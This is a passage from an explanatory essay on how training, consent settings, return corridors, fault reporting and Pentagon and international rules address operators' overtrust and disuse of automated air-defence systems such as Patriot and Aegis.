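Warnings against overtrust can produce disuse, and a course that scores trainees only on the errors they catch will not reveal it. Instructors can reduce the problem by telling crews that errors are more common in training than in service, by varying the error rate with the conditions, and by penalising missed missiles as well as shots at friendly aircraft. The aim is what Hawley and colleagues call situation-specific trust, though they doubt that even well-prepared crews can always achieve it.

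Training cannot include every failure. Engineers cannot simulate a fault they do not know about, and before Karbala, Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce even the false tracks that crews had already seen. Explaining a system's flaws to crews can partly make up for this. Hawley and colleagues cite work by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder, who found that people can manage imperfect automation if they know its flaws and their causes beforehand, though an aid that is right less than 75% of the time is worse than none. Hawley and colleagues therefore want the Army to test systems until they fail and then show crews the results, which crews had not seen before 2003.

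### Exercises against bias

Other exercises try to change how people weigh a machine's advice in general. A 2026 dissertation tested three of them against a control condition, with 156 participants doing AI-assisted intelligence tasks. The exercises were asking adversarial questions, generating alternative scenarios, and using an aid for reasoning about probabilities. Adversarial questioning worked best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control condition, and it helped most when the evidence was ambiguous.

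The reported effect size (d = 1.30) means that the average person who used adversarial questioning did better than about 90% of the control group. That is a very large effect for such a simple exercise, and the study needs replicating. Accuracy is a good measure because both rejecting good advice and following bad advice lower it, provided that the test's mix of good and bad advice resembles real work. The exercise takes too long for a Patriot operator with ten seconds to decide, though an officer with half an hour for each proposed target could use it.

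Kahn and colleagues compared West Point cadets with civilians but did not test any training, so the difference between the groups may come from the kind of people West Point admits. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nevertheless treats the experiment as evidence that training works. Horowitz was more careful, telling Defense One that the result suggests such training "could be effective" and that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military.

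The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians did. They rejected good advice about as often, though the researchers' count of those rejections is doubtful. If the count is roughly right, the cadets were less prone to overtrust but about as prone to disuse.

### Consent before firing

Doctrine can change how a battery acts when its crew does not intervene. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, which it said would require new software, displays and training. The Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators' explicit consent before the battery engages a track. The setting replaced the improvised practice of keeping launchers on standby.

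If Hawley's account of the order at Karbala is right, Weapon Safe would probably have prevented that launch, because readying the launchers would not by itself have fired a missile. It would not have prevented the Tornado shootdown, because that crew chose to fire.

Who may change the setting also matters. The Air Force has operational control of Patriot units, and after the second shootdown it withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. No Patriot fired again during the invasion, but there were no more ballistic missiles to engage, so the rule's drawbacks never became apparent. An Air Force controller may know about friendly aircraft that a battery cannot identify. But a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission to fire, and a battery as isolated as the one that shot down the Tornado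 might not be able to reach the controller.

Human approval takes time even when the decision stays inside the shelter. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and the crew needs five seconds to approve each engagement, it can approve 12, and the other eight go unopposed. Hawley favours more human control but accepts this objection, warning that in a mass attack, operators who trust the machine too little may supervise it so closely that they cannot keep up.

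The usual reply is to require an operator's consent before the system fires, and to allow automatic fire only as an exception. Cowen and Williams (2021) recommend this in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, with automatic fire reserved for situations that leave almost no time to respond. They work for a human-factors company, and their essay proposes experiments but reports none.

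A crew could also approve a group of tracks at once, such as everything that rises from one launch area. A single five-second decision would then cover all 20 missiles, along with any friendly aircraft the software wrongly put in the group. With either approach, someone has to notice when conditions change and have the authority to respond. If a battery may lose contact with headquarters, its crew needs to know in advance what it is allowed to do alone.

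### Return corridors and fault reports

The Defense Science Board also wanted safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. A corridor gives the crew evidence that does not depend on a working transponder. In the earlier example with a million observations, the odds against a "missile" label being right were about 11 to 1. If 90% of returning aircraft keep to the corridor and 2% of missiles happen to fly along it, those odds rise to about 500 to 1 for a track inside the corridor and fall to about 1.1 to 1 for a track outside it.

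The corridor therefore protects the aircraft that use it, but makes a "missile" label on any other aircraft more convincing. Some aircraft outside it will be damaged or lost, and may also have a broken transponder. An enemy who learns where the corridor is can send missiles along it.

Corridors were in use before 2003, and the 1987 Patriot already gave a track points for staying in one. They help only if the crew or the software considers them. *Vincennes*, for example, fired on an airliner that was inside its airway. The board did not estimate how many losses corridors would prevent.

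The crew of *Gettysburg* lacked information about its own equipment. When crews are required to report faults, the next watch and the fleet's commanders can learn how little a missing IFF reply means. But sailors on *Gettysburg* had not properly reported the faults they knew about, and a stricter order would rely on the same people. A console warning that IFF has stopped working would alert the crew without relying on anyone to report the fault.

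According to TWZ, one Navy officer told reporters that the service had begun 15 training initiatives, and another said that it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including the IFF problem. Neither officer reported results from the training or the fixes.

The Navy could measure overtrust in identification friend or foe (IFF) systems by disabling IFF without warning in simulator exercises and timing how long each watch team takes to notice. Comparing teams tested before the new training with others tested after it would show whether the training had reduced overtrust. The Navy should also include exercises in which IFF works, to check that teams have not started to ignore valid replies.

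### Training or redesign?

Another objection is that training makes crews responsible for design faults. Cowen and Williams write that no amount of training can compensate for confusing displays. The *Gettysburg* inquiry held the captain responsible for the shootdown, although software faults had helped mislead his crew.

The objection is a weak reason to abandon training, though it does show why other fixes are needed too. Hawley's team put little of the blame for the 2003 shootdowns on the operators but still asked for better training, because crews have to use a flawed console until someone replaces it. Redesign also creates new training needs. Hawley recalled in Armed Forces Journal that his team was mildly surprised that changes to Patriot's design kept changing how crews had to use it, and therefore what they had to learn.

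One way to decide between redesigning the console and giving crews more practice is to put several well-trained crews through the same simulated event. If most make the same mistake at the same point, the designers should change the console. If only a few do, more practice will probably help.

### Official rules

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Its 2023 version requires interfaces that show trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also provide feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The first requirement addresses the confusion over launcher status at Karbala, and the second the failed IFF on *Gettysburg*. But a written requirement does not quickly change the equipment in service. The IFF failure went unnoticed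 almost two years after the 2023 version appeared, on a ship designed decades earlier.

The directive also requires a system to be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review for "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The review exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or mass attacks, which is much of what Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx do. Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the directive prohibits no particular weapon and does not cover early research.

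On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, within 90 days according to Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited operators' use of their own judgement.

International texts are looser. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding. Under it, states should train personnel to understand what their systems can and cannot do, partly to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". That clause covers overtrust but not disuse, so a crew that rejected all of a system's advice would satisfy it. In 2025, the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons was working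 on a draft that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but did not specify how much time or evidence an operator needs.

Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes more specific rules in a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law and require ways for operators to intervene or take manual control. It would also require the Pentagon's test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

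The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would include cases like the *Hessen*'s failed shots at an American drone, but not the ordinary engagements needed to calculate how often such cases occur. A separate clause would require systems to record the data and logic behind their target selection. Those records could cover the ordinary engagements if they also showed what the operator did, including when the operator held fire.
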